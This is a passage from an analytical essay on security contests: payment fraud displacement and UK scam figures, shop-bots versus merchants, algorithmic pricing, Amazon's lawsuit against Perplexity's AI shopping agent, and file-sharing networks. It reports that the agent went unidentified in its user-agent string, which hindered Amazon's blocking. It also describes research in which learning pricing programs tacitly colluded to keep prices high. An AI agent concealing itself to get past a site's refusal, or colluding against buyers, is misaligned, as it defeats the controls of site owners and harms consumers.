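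Conroy is right to compare fraud losses with online spending. If fraud only grows along with online shopping, losses stay the same share of spending, but the share rises if thieves are moving from shops to websites. The Kansas City Fed reports that the rate of remote fraud rose significantly in many countries in the 2000s, immediately after they adopted chips. This supports displacement better than a rise in total losses would, although other things could have raised the rate in the same years. For example, American Banker's *EMV's counterintuitive effect on fraud trends* blames data breaches, which gave thieves more card numbers.

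Countries adopted chip cards at different times, which allows a stronger test. If chips pushed fraud into remote payments, the rate of remote fraud should jump in each country soon after it adopted them, but not in countries that still relied on magnetic stripes. Without that comparison, the timing makes partial displacement likely but doesn't show how large it was.

### Strong authentication and the move to the payer

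European lawmakers next targeted online payments. Since 2020, EU rules have required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which means the customer must give two proofs of different kinds, such as a password and a code sent to their phone, or a fingerprint and the phone itself. A stolen card number alone is then not enough to make a payment.

According to joint figures from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025), card fraud in 2024 was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The law does not require strong authentication there, and merchants often do not use it.

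That ratio does not measure how much fraud authentication prevents. *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) notes that cross-border payments generally had higher fraud rates than domestic ones. Thieves may also choose recipients outside the area because the checks there are weaker, in which case part of the factor of 17 is displacement. Britain has a similar problem with foreign sellers. According to Which?, firms based overseas processed 75 percent of the remote card fraud linked to online sales in 2024, and some scammers switched between merchant accounts in different markets to stay below the thresholds for a ban.

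Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn as scams overtake security controls* (2025) reports that authenticated bank transfers can have higher fraud rates than unauthenticated ones. This is probably because banks authenticate large or risky payments more consistently, rather than because authentication increases fraud.

Fraudsters found two ways around the check. First, they used payments that are exempt from it, such as contactless purchases and remote payments that the bank's own analysis rates as low-risk. Card thieves often make repeated small payments that fit the exemptions. Second, they got customers to complete the check. British criminals persuade people to read out one-time codes, then use the codes to approve a purchase or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet on the criminal's phone.

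UK Finance credits the codes with reducing the average loss, even though thieves get around them. Between 2016 and 2025, the average loss per case of remote purchase fraud fell from £300 to £132, while the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. Thieves now need more than twice as many cards to steal the same amount. This may not hinder them much, since Which? cites estimates that sellers offered 142 million stolen card records on the dark web in 2025.

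Criminals can also persuade the victim to send a bank transfer instead of using a card. This kind of fraud accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent transfers in the area in 2024, up sharply from the year before. Transfer fraud came to €2.5 billion, compared with €1.3 billion for cards. Customers bore about 85 percent of the losses on transfers but 38 percent of those on cards, because a bank can argue that a customer who approved a payment is responsible for it.

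Total payment fraud in the area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. More recent national figures suggest the rise continued. In Ireland, fraud losses grew by more than a quarter in 2025 to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

### Scams in which the victim pays

British figures count unauthorised and authorised fraud separately. In unauthorised fraud, a thief makes the payment with someone else's card or account. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal deceives the account holder into making it. Losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5 percent in 2025 to £703.4 million, while losses from authorised fraud rose by 19 percent to £576.4 million.

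Authorised scams come in two forms. In a diversion scam, the victim means to pay someone genuine, but a criminal redirects the money, for instance by posing as the victim's bank or by sending a builder's invoice with a false account number. In a false-payee scam, the victim pays the intended person, but that person is a criminal offering a car, an investment or a romance that does not exist. The table adds up the eight scam types that UK Finance reports, in millions of pounds.

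| Year | Unauthorised fraud | Diversion scams | False-payee scams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 783.8 | 220.3 | 200.5 | 1,204.6 |
| 2021 | 730.4 | 284.2 | 298.8 | 1,313.6 |
| 2022 | 726.9 | 240.5 | 244.6 | 1,212.1 |
| 2023 | 708.7 | 198.1 | 261.5 | 1,168.4 |
| 2024 | 744.2 | 160.1 | 323.9 | 1,228.2 |
| 2025 | 703.4 | 139.3 | 437.2 | 1,279.8 |

Banks have better tools against diversion scams. Before a transfer, a British bank checks whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account, and it can warn the customer that a real bank would never ask them to move money to a "safe account". Losses to impersonators of the police or a bank fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, the lowest figure in a series that began in 2020.

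Name checks and warnings do little against a false payee, because the name matches and a customer who trusts the payee is likely to ignore a warning. The payments may look normal at first, since the criminals tend to start with small amounts. Victims of romance scams made 9.7 payments on average. Losses to investment scams reached a record £221.5 million in 2025, 40 percent more than the year before.

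Between 2021 and 2025, losses to diversion scams fell by £144.9 million and losses to false-payee scams rose by £138.4 million, but the annual figures don't support the almost complete displacement these totals suggest. In 2022, losses to both fell. In 2025, false-payee losses rose by £113.3 million while diversion losses fell by only £20.8 million, so even complete displacement would account for less than a fifth of the rise. Some of the 2025 losses also belong to earlier years, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank confirms it, not when the victim pays.

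The two kinds of scam also demand different skills. Someone who phones strangers and pretends to be their bank needs to frighten them for an hour, whereas an investment fraudster needs convincing advertisements and perhaps months of conversation. Some gangs may have switched, but others could have started in investment fraud because social media made victims easy to find.

The trend continued into 2026. In the first half of the year, scam losses rose 22 percent from a year earlier to £316 million, while unauthorised losses fell 2 percent to £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

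### Who bears the loss

A British bank has to refund an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, so it has always had a reason to stop card thieves. Until recently it had less reason to stop scams. Some banks followed a voluntary code on refunding victims, but the Payment Systems Regulator did not make refunds compulsory until October 2024. The rules also divide liability between the sending and receiving banks (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026), so the receiving bank, which holds the criminal's account, now loses money if it fails to notice that the account is being used for fraud.

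The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities that pay by Faster Payments or CHAPS, two domestic transfer systems. The maximum refund is normally £85,000, and victims must claim within 13 months. In the first 15 months, banks refunded 89 percent of the losses that fell within the rules. UK Finance reports a refund rate of 61 percent for all scams in 2025, including those outside the rules.

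In July 2026 the regulator published an independent evaluation, which concluded that the regulator's scam policies had reduced losses and brought net benefits in their first year. This seems to conflict with UK Finance's figures, which show that scam losses through Faster Payments rose by 20 percent in 2025. Both could be right if the evaluators compared losses with an estimate of what would have happened without the policies, or if many of the scams that banks confirmed in 2025 had begun before the rules took effect.

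A scammer gets the same money whether or not the bank later refunds the victim, so refund rules can affect scammers only by making banks more careful. If banks are more careful with payments they would have to refund, scams should move to payments outside the rules. The rules don't cover international transfers or transfers within the same bank, and Which? points to sharp increases in scams through both. In 2025, the number of international scam payments doubled, and the number within the same bank more than tripled.

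Losses on international transfers rose by £19.7 million and losses on transfers within the same bank by £2.5 million, together about a quarter of the year's increase in scam losses. Most of the increase came through Faster Payments, the main route that the rules do cover.

Criminals also appear to be persuading more victims to pay by card. Cavaglieri's *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund* describes how a scammer may get the victim to approve a card payment to a cryptocurrency exchange, from which the money then disappears. The refund rules cover only bank transfers, and the usual card protections rarely help because the exchange is a legitimate company that provided the service the customer paid for.

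The evidence for this shift is thin. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, received 3,653 complaints in 2025 about authorised card payments at the firms Cavaglieri examined. It says that complaints about scams involving several payment types have kept rising. But the number of complaints depends on how often banks refuse refunds as well as on how many scams there are, and complaints can arrive long after the payment. The payment company Revolut, which had the most complaints, said such cases had fallen by 35 percent in its own data. UK Finance does not yet publish figures on card scams, so the official scam total can fall when scammers move victims from bank transfers to card payments.

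### Is displacement ever complete?

In Cavaglieri's article, Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, a supplier of fraud-detection software, compares fraud to a balloon that expands elsewhere when squeezed. If that were exactly true, security measures would change only how people lose money. Researchers can test this by dividing the losses a measure causes elsewhere by the losses it prevents on the route it closes, a ratio that would equal one if Frost's comparison were exact.

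Criminologists have studied this ratio for ordinary crime for decades and have usually found it to be below one. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. It found displacement in 26 percent of 574 observations and the opposite, a fall in crime that the project had not targeted, in 27 percent. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall comparison, less crime tended to move to nearby areas than the project prevented.

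A German case shows why displacement may be small. From 1980 the police could fine motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet, so opportunistic thieves without helmets were easy to notice. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, found that motorcycle thefts fell by about two thirds over the next six years, while car thefts rose by a small fraction of that fall. Many of these thieves apparently wanted an easy ride on a motorcycle and did not see a locked car as a substitute.

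Payment fraud probably displaces more easily than burglary or joyriding. A fraudster can try another bank from the same desk, whereas a burglar has to travel to find an unguarded street, and professional fraudsters are less likely than joyriders to give up. Changing methods still takes effort, though, because a gang that knows how to copy magnetic stripes may not know how to run a fake investment scheme.

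When one route was closed, only part of the card fraud in Britain seems to have moved to another. Losses on British cards fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025. Card counterfeiting almost disappeared in that period, and remote purchase losses also fell slightly in cash terms. Fraud could still have moved from cards to bank-transfer scams, which the card figures leave out.

Losses also move between routes when customers do. Fraud through internet banking fell from £159.7 million in 2020 to £52.6 million in 2025, while fraud through mobile banking apps doubled to £43.9 million. UK Finance attributes much of this change to customers who now bank on their phones, so the figures alone don't show displacement. Open Banking (2026) likewise reports that firms see fraud through its systems growing roughly in line with the number of payments made through them.

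### What the totals can and cannot measure

Total British losses to payment fraud rose from £1.20 billion in 2020 to £1.28 billion in 2025, an increase below inflation, while the number of cases rose by a third. The new defences that banks introduced over those five years may have limited losses as people moved more of their spending online, or they may have had little effect. This cannot be determined from the totals, because they do not show what losses would have been without the defences.

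The banks offer one estimate of that missing number. They say they stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 that criminals attempted to steal. The calculation is

1.68 / (1.68 + 0.70) = 0.71,

where 0.70 is the unauthorised loss in billions of pounds. The £576.4 million that victims lost to scams appears nowhere in it. Adding scam losses to the denominator would reduce the figure to 57p, although that is too harsh because banks also stop some scams. For example, a scheme in which bank staff call the police when a customer seems to be a victim prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025.

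The amount prevented is also less certain than the amount lost. A bank cannot always know whether a payment it refused was fraudulent. If a thief tries the same £500 purchase on five stolen cards and fails on four, the banks may count £2,000 as saved, though the thief wanted only £500 of goods.

The same figure can also support opposite conclusions. UK Finance treats the 11 percent rise in prevented fraud as a sign that criminals are attacking more. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection technology and wrote a joint foreword to the report, say that criminals have to work harder for the same results. Both explanations are plausible for card fraud, which has the longest record, because attempted fraud (prevented plus successful) rose by 20 percent between 2016 and 2025, while the share that banks stopped rose from 61 to 69 percent.

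European totals also depend heavily on the definition. The value of fraudulent card payments rose 4 percent in 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*, while the EBA's own announcement reports a 29 percent rise in card losses.

Payment firms supply the data behind nearly all these figures. UK Finance checks its members' submissions for errors and implausible changes, but it also represents those members and uses the results to argue that technology and telecommunications companies should help pay for fraud prevention. Its main evidence is that 66 percent of scam cases in 2025 began online. That share comes from victims' accounts, which UK Finance cannot check case by case, and online cases made up only 32 percent of losses. The online share of cases fell from 78 percent in 2022, but the share with no known origin grew from 1 to 11 percent over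 the same period, so the decline may only mean that banks know less about where scams begin.

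## Withholding information: shop-bots and the merchants who block them

A merchant who turns away a shop-bot may lose the customer who sent it, whereas a bank loses nothing when it turns away a card thief. Merchants who dislike price comparison have therefore had to choose between blocking shop-bots, confusing them and doing business with them.

Fawcett gave no merchants or dates for this contest, but computer scientists and economists have documented many of the moves on each side.

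### How a shop-bot extracts prices

BargainFinder, an early shop-bot, compared music CD prices using code its programmers wrote separately for each shop. When three researchers at the University of Washington tried it, three of its eight shops blocked it and three returned prices. At the other two it found nothing, although the researchers could find the CDs there by hand. They suspected the code for those shops was faulty or out of date.

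Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld (1997), in *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web*, replaced the hand-written code with a program that works out each shop's format for itself. Their ShopBot needs only the address of a shop's home page. It follows links from there to find forms that might search the catalogue, ignoring those that ask for a name or phone number. It then learns what a search result looks like at that shop:

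1. It searches for products that do not exist, such as "qrsabcdummynosuchprod", and records the shop's "not found" page.
2. It searches for popular products. Any page that differs from the "not found" page should contain results. ShopBot strips off the top and bottom, which are the same on every results page.
3. It reduces each remaining line to its formatting, so that a bullet point with some words, a link and more words becomes "bullet, text, link, text". It then picks the pattern whose lines most often contain text, a price and the required product details.

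This takes 5 to 15 minutes per shop. When a shopper later asks for a product, ShopBot searches all the shops at once and lists the matching lines by price.

ShopBot relies on habits that merchants have good reason to keep. They provide a search form so that customers can find things, describe all their products in the same format, and start each product on a new line because that is easier to read. A merchant who dropped these habits to block ShopBot would also frustrate human customers. In a test on ten online software shops, found by someone unfamiliar with the program, ShopBot could search all ten, though it had to be given the address of the search page at one.

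The researchers also asked seven people to find the best prices for four pieces of software. Those with ShopBot took about 13 minutes on average. Those with only their web browser's search tools took 58 minutes, and those who also had a list of shop addresses took 112, perhaps because they worked through the list. Seven people are too few for exact comparisons, but the gap is large. According to the University of Washington's *Software robot uses UW technology to ease on-line shopping* (1997), Jango, a commercial successor the university announced that year, could even start an order.

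### When a shop changes its pages

A wrapper is a program that uses a page's layout to extract data from it. When the layout changes, the wrapper may return nothing or, worse, the wrong data. ShopBot could recover by repeating its learning phase, but only after somebody noticed the change.

At first people repaired wrappers by hand, which *Web Data Extraction, Applications and Techniques* (2012) describes as adequate for a few pages but not for many. *Wrapper Maintenance* (Lerman, Minton and Knoblock, 2011; first published in 2003) describes a program that detects broken wrappers and repairs them. The program learns what the data look like, regardless of where they appear on the page. Street addresses, for example, tend to begin with a number followed by a capitalised word. If a wrapper starts returning "addresses" that do not fit this pattern, the page has probably changed. The program then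 searches the new page for text that does fit and learns the new layout from those examples.

Lerman and colleagues monitored 27 wrappers for a year. Their program detected 35 of the 37 changes that occurred, but about one in four of its alarms was false. In a separate test on ten sites, the repaired wrappers extracted 80 percent of the data they should have, and 90 percent of what they returned was correct.

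Redesigning pages does little to stop shop-bots that can adjust to the new format automatically. If a merchant changed its page format every week, ShopBot would need at most an hour of extra computing a month, while the merchant would have to pay for the redesigns and its customers would have to get used to them.

But these repair tools are weak evidence of co-evolution. *Automatic Wrapper Adaptation by Tree Edit Distance Matching* (2011) reports that small local changes to web pages are unpredictable and much more common than complete redesigns. Sites change their pages for many reasons, and wrapper makers would have needed automatic repair even if no merchant had tried to stop them, so most of this history is concept drift.

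### Blocked addresses, hidden prices and eBay's lawsuit

Blocking a program's network address is clearly a response to the program. The three shops that shut out BargainFinder did this, and the auction site eBay did it to Bidder's Edge on a larger scale. Bidder's Edge ran a website that let people search many auction sites at once, and it used a program to copy eBay's listings. After licence talks broke down, eBay blocked 169 addresses that it believed Bidder's Edge was using. Bidder's Edge began sending its requests through other computers, and eBay sued.

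In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using an automated program to collect data from eBay's site without permission. The program made about 100,000 requests a day, at most around 1.5 percent of eBay's traffic, which was too few to overwhelm the site. The judge reasoned that if Bidder's Edge could do this, other companies would follow, and together they might slow eBay down. The court based its order on trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with other people's movable property. In 2003 California's highest court narrowed the rule in a case about unwanted email, holding that it did not apply unless the messages damaged the computer system or impaired its working.

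This exchange meets Janzen's standard for co-evolution because eBay's block responded to the copying, and the rerouting responded to the block. Merchants turned to the courts because a shop-bot operator can cheaply change network addresses to get around a block, whereas an injunction applies to the operator at any address.

Some merchants hide the price instead of blocking the bot. Many American online shops show certain prices only after the customer has put the item in the basket. They often do this because they have agreed with the manufacturer not to advertise below a minimum price, so the practice is not always aimed at shop-bots. Hiding the price this way does little against a program that can fill a basket, as Jango could in 1997.

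### Letting the shop-bot in and spoiling the comparison

Merchants can also allow price comparison but make it less useful. The best evidence comes from *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009), a study of Pricewatch, a price-comparison site for computer parts. Dozens of small shops sold almost identical parts there and got most of their customers from the site. The shops entered their own prices, which Pricewatch listed from lowest to highest.

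Pricewatch's list ignored delivery charges in its early days. Some shops advertised a memory module for $1 and added a $40 "shipping and handling" fee at checkout. (Doorenbos and colleagues had planned to give ShopBot rough price expectations for such cases, because a $1 encyclopedia was probably an error and not a bargain.) Pricewatch then required every shop to offer ground delivery for no more than a fixed amount, $11 for memory, and displayed the charge beside the price. Many shops charged exactly $11. Others left the column blank, and one warned that standard orders might take two weeks to arrive. Pricewatch later ranked offers by the total including delivery, which seemed to work for customers content with ground delivery.

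The fight over delivery charges is the clearest case of co-evolution in the shop-bot contest, although the merchants used the website voluntarily. The website made each rule in response to a merchant's trick, and merchants then responded with a new one.

Programs that collected prices automatically were easier to fool. When Ellison and Ellison searched Yahoo's shopping site for a memory module in 2001, the five cheapest results came from merchants who had got the program to record their price as zero. Clicking through showed the real prices, which were 50 to 100 percent higher than on Pricewatch. Yahoo's program had also misread the price or product type in the next hundred or so results.

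The most popular trick on Pricewatch was to advertise a poor product very cheaply and then sell the customer something better. One shop preselected several extras on its order page and charged $15.91 more for three-day delivery, which cost the shop about $4 more to provide. Other shops gave no warranty on the advertised item, or kept 20 percent of the price if the customer returned it.

To measure the effect, Ellison and Ellison recorded the lowest prices for four types of memory module every hour from May 2000 to May 2001. One retailer gave them daily sales and costs for its two websites, each of which sold a low, a medium and a high grade of every type. Demand for the low grade was very sensitive to price, with elasticities between −17 and −33, so a price rise of 1 percent would cut sales by roughly 16 to 28 percent.

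Position on the list accounted for most of this. Moving from first place to seventh cut a website's sales of low-grade modules by 83 percent, medium-grade by 66 percent and high-grade by 51 percent. The list ranked only the low-grade modules, so people who wanted better memory were also choosing a shop by its low-grade price.

Under a standard pricing rule, the most profitable markup, as a share of the price, is one divided by the price elasticity of demand. The retailer earned a higher markup than this.

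| Memory module | Markup on low grade | Markup on high grade | Average markup | Markup implied by elasticity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 MB, slower | −0.7% | 27.3% | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| 128 MB, faster | −2.5% | 26.9% | 11.5% | 3.6% |
| 256 MB, slower | 4.3% | 24.3% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| 256 MB, faster | 2.9% | 24.9% | 15.8% | 4.7% |

High-margin upgrades do not by themselves explain the difference, because competing shops could spend that profit on even lower advertised prices. Ellison and Ellison's explanation is that price cuts attract customers who are less likely to upgrade. Suppose a shop sells the poor module at cost, and 40 percent of its customers buy an upgrade that earns it $10, for an average profit of $4 per customer. If the shop cuts its advertised price by $1, the newcomers are mostly bargain hunters, and perhaps only 10 percent of them upgrade. The shop then earns an average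 of $1 per newcomer from upgrades, which only offsets the price cut. It also earns $1 less from each existing customer, so its total profit falls.

The sales data fit this explanation. When one of the websites was first on a list for 256 MB modules, 63 percent of the modules it sold were low-grade, compared with 35 percent when it was tenth. Allowing for this effect, Ellison and Ellison predicted average markups of 8 to 13 percent, close to the actual markups.

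The sales figures come from a single retailer in an unusual market, and nobody knows how price-sensitive the customers would have been if the shops had described their products clearly. According to the study, shops agreed to be listed because they would otherwise have lost customers to listed rivals. A shop that listed a decent module on fair terms would appear below dozens of cheaper offers, so even honest sellers had to advertise a bad product.

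### Sellers who reprice by program

Merchants can also use their own programs to set prices. *Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) models a market in which some buyers use a shop-bot to find the lowest price and the rest pick a seller at random. Each seller resets its price from time to time. In one version, a seller always chooses the price that would earn it the most if its rivals left theirs unchanged.

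Suppose two sellers offer the same item to 200 buyers. The item costs a seller 0.50 and is worth 1.00 to every buyer. Three quarters of the buyers, or 150, compare prices and choose the cheaper seller, and the other 50 split evenly between the two. The cheaper seller gets 175 buyers and the more expensive one gets 25.

If both sellers start near 1.00, each gains by slightly undercutting the other, because a tiny cut brings in 150 more buyers. The price falls step by step until, at about 0.57, the cheaper seller earns 175 × 0.0714, or 12.50. The other seller could earn the same by giving up on the price comparers and charging its 25 random buyers 1.00, since 25 × 0.50 = 12.50. Below about 0.57, undercutting earns less than that, so the next seller to reset its price goes back to 1.00. The rival can then raise its price from 0.57 to just under 1.00 and keep all 175 buyers, which increases its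 profit from 12.50 to almost 87.50. Then the undercutting starts again.

With S sellers, a unit cost c, a value v to buyers, and a share w of buyers who compare prices, the lowest point of the cycle is

p* = c + (1 − w)(v − c) / (1 − w + wS).

In the example, undercutting stops at 0.50 + 0.125/1.75, or 0.571. If only half the buyers compared prices, it would stop at 0.67, and if all of them did, it would stop at the cost of 0.50. A merchant who makes comparison harder raises the price floor for every seller. Buyers who never use a shop-bot also benefit from those who do, because a seller chosen at random will be cheaper for most of the cycle.

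Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle, and it occurred long before pricing programs, for example at Canadian petrol stations. As in the spam filter game, the cycle continues because each side gives its best reply to the other's last move. Greenwald and Kephart prove that their market has no stable set of fixed prices. In the only equilibrium they find, sellers choose prices at random, as defenders choose thresholds in the model of Dritsoula and colleagues.

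In the example, sellers earn more from the price war than they would by pricing at random. If the price falls steadily from 1.00 to 0.57, it averages about 0.79, and each seller earns an average of about 29 per round, compared with 12.50 at the random-price equilibrium. In Greenwald and Kephart's simulations with five sellers, they also earned about twice as much from price cycles as from random pricing.

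A much simpler program, which needed no information about buyers or rivals, did better still. It kept moving its price in one direction while its profit rose and reversed it when profit fell. Five sellers using the program drifted to prices near 1.00 and, without communicating, earned 84 percent of the most they could have earned by fixing prices together. But a seller that undercut its rivals took much of their profit when it joined them.

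### Repricing programs in real markets

For four months, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) followed the prices of 1,641 best-selling products on Amazon, where independent merchants sell alongside the company. To detect pricing programs, they looked for sellers whose prices closely tracked another price, such as the lowest on offer. They found more than 500 probable users of such programs. These sellers won the "Buy Box", the offer that a customer gets by default, more often than others, even when they were not the cheapest. In Greenwald and Kephart's model, by contrast, the lowest price wins every customer who compares.

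Calvano and colleagues (2020) replaced fixed rules with programs that learn by trial and error. In a simulated market, these programs learned, without exchanging messages, to charge more than competing sellers would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the others cut theirs too, then gradually returned to the high level. This response makes undercutting unprofitable and so protects the high price. Greenwald and Kephart's simple program has no such defence, so a single undercutting seller could exploit it.

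Simulated programs train for very long periods against the same opponents, so a field study is more convincing. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations did not reveal when they adopted it, so the researchers inferred the dates from abrupt shifts in how often and how quickly each station changed its prices. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This is consistent with the programs competing less with each other, though any error in the inferred dates would weaken the result.

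Sellers who use repricing services usually choose from a short list of rules, and their choice affects how competitive the market is. In the two-seller example, suppose both programs raise the price back to 1.00 when it falls to 0.90 instead of 0.57. Prices then cycle between 0.90 and 1.00, and buyers pay about 0.95 on average, even though an observer would still see constant undercutting.

Merchants that use pricing programs also seek price information. A program that undercuts rivals needs to know their prices, and Greenwald and Kephart expected it to get those prices from a shop-bot. In their simulations, a seller that repriced faster than the others earned much more, so they predicted that sellers would request prices more and more often, overloading the shop-bots and, in turn, the shops. They expected shop-bots to start charging for price information, and shops to start charging shop-bots.

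### From blocking to price feeds

When money began to change hands, it was mostly merchants paying the comparison sites to list them. Yahoo took a royalty on every sale its merchants made through its shopping site. E-Commerce Times' *Will Shopping Agents Trigger Price Wars?* described merchants who paid commissions to websites that sent them customers, and two of those websites, Bizrate and eBates, passed some of the money on to shoppers as rebates of up to 25 percent.

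Merchants also began to supply their own prices, as those on Pricewatch already did. Google required shops to upload a file of products and prices for its shopping service, and in 2012 it made the listings in the United States paid advertisements. When shops send their prices directly, they don't have to worry about a bot misreading them, and the comparison site doesn't have to repair its wrappers.

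The arrangement suited both sides because neither could easily defeat the other. Greenwald and Kephart cite the economist Brad DeLong and the lawyer Michael Froomkin, who pointed out in 1998 that merchants could not legally agree among themselves to keep shop-bots out. Any one merchant could gain by sponsoring a bot, and those who refused would lose sales. Banks and payment thieves cannot reach a similar arrangement because a thief has nothing to offer a bank.

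Bots and merchants mostly stopped fighting, but shoppers had no part in their deal, and the rankings may not serve shoppers' interests. A comparison site paid by merchants has a reason to favour those that pay most, and a site with enough visitors can favour its own services. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own shopping service better placement in search results than rival comparison sites.

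### AI shopping agents and Amazon's suit against Perplexity

An AI shopping agent can use a website much as a person does, so it does not need a feed from the merchant, and a new page layout does not necessarily break it. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant. When a user asks for a product from Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions about where to go next.

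Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Browsers normally send each website a short text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the program. Perplexity chose not to identify the assistant in this string, which made it harder for Amazon to tell the assistant from an ordinary customer and block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon had blocked the assistant once.

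Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon's strongest precedent was a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures, a service that let people manage several social networks in one place. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform may revoke another company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. In March 2026 a district judge accepted that Perplexity had the users' permission but not Amazon's, and temporarily barred its assistant from customers' Amazon accounts.

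The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. The central question in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) was who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the law punishes a person or company that does so without authorisation. The judges held that the assistant is a tool, not a person. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the user accesses the store, with the assistant's help. The judges distinguished the Facebook case partly because the court there had assumed that Power Ventures had access. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

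Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling concerned only the temporary ban and sent Amazon's claims back to the district court.

The decision is narrow. Amazon can still set conditions in its terms of service, but it cannot use the hacking laws to keep out agents that run on a shopper's own machine (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). An agent that logged in from its maker's servers with the customer's password would look more like Power Ventures, and a court might treat it differently.

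### The case for each side

The argument for shop-bots is that shoppers are allowed to look at a public price and buy at it, so they should be free to have a program do this for them. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details. Shoppers who compare prices also benefit those who don't, as the two-seller example shows. Amazon has its own reason to exclude rival agents, because it launched AI shopping agents in 2025.

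Merchants' traffic argument, which succeeded against Bidder's Edge, is weak against an agent in a customer's browser, because the agent mostly loads pages the customer would otherwise have loaded. Their security argument is stronger. The district judge found strong evidence that Perplexity obtained private information from customers' accounts and sent it to its own servers. Customers who permit this may not understand the risk. Amazon also argued that Perplexity's assistant acts far more independently than Safari, since Perplexity's servers direct it and Perplexity has likened it to "an efficient human shopper".

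Merchants also lose income when an agent replaces a human visitor. Greenwald and Kephart noted in 1999 that programs are unwelcome visitors because advertisements do not influence them. A shop that covers part of its costs by showing advertisements or persuading people to add to their order would have to recover the money elsewhere, probably through higher prices. The loss is real, but it is not obviously a reason for the law to protect these practices, since the tricks on Pricewatch also brought in income that depended on shoppers not comparing everything.

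Instead of blocking bots, a site can charge them. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers and to test a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page. These crawlers mostly collect text for AI companies rather than shop, but merchants could treat shopping agents the same way. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT for which the merchant pays a fee, much as merchants came to pay comparison sites.

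Both charging and selective blocking require the merchant to know which visitors are programs. Agents have little reason to identify themselves if merchants then shut them out, and Amazon's hacking claims have so far not given them a reason to. Merchants who want to keep agents out must therefore detect them, which is a classification problem like spam filtering. If most visitors are people, even an accurate detector will block many of them by mistake, just as banks' programs flag many honest payments. Blocking actual agents may also lose the merchant sales, because most of them are probably shopping for a customer.

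## Changing the network and the law: file sharing and its enforcement

Record labels and film studios faced much the same choice as online merchants. They could try to block the people who copied their work, or sell it online in a form that competed with the free copies. For the first few years they mostly tried to block. File sharers had an advantage that spammers lack, because they could rebuild the network where the contest took place.

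### How the networks changed

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft (2002) used "darknet" for all the networks and methods by which people share copies, from swapped cassettes to Napster. They listed five things that sharing needs: a way to add files, a network to carry them, devices to play them, a way to search, and storage. Enforcement tries to take away one of the five, and by 2002 legal action had mostly targeted search.

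The first big online music collections were ordinary websites that kept all their files on one server. Copyright holders wrote to the universities and companies that hosted them, and the sites soon disappeared from the mainstream. Napster, launched in 1999, left the files on its users' computers and kept only the index. The labels could no longer get at the stored files, but Napster still controlled the index, and a court ordered it to filter it. As the catalogue shrank, users left and took their own files with them, which shrank it further.

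Gnutella had no central index and no company in charge. A user's program sent each search to the few computers it was connected to, and they passed it on to their neighbours. If every computer has four connections and a search travels seven steps, it reaches at most 4 + 12 + 36 + … = 4,372 computers. One search could therefore generate thousands of messages, when most people had slow telephone modems, and still miss any file further away.

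Kazaa's designers compromised by turning some of the more powerful computers into "supernodes", each with a small Napster-style index of its neighbours' files. Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2005), in *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*, found 20,000 to 30,000 supernodes in 2004, each serving about 115 other computers. A search visited only a few supernodes, so it used little network capacity but could miss files. No court order could remove an index scattered over so many private machines. The labels could still sue the companies that distributed the software, and in 2005 the US Supreme Court held that Grokster, whose program used the same network, was liable for promoting infringement.

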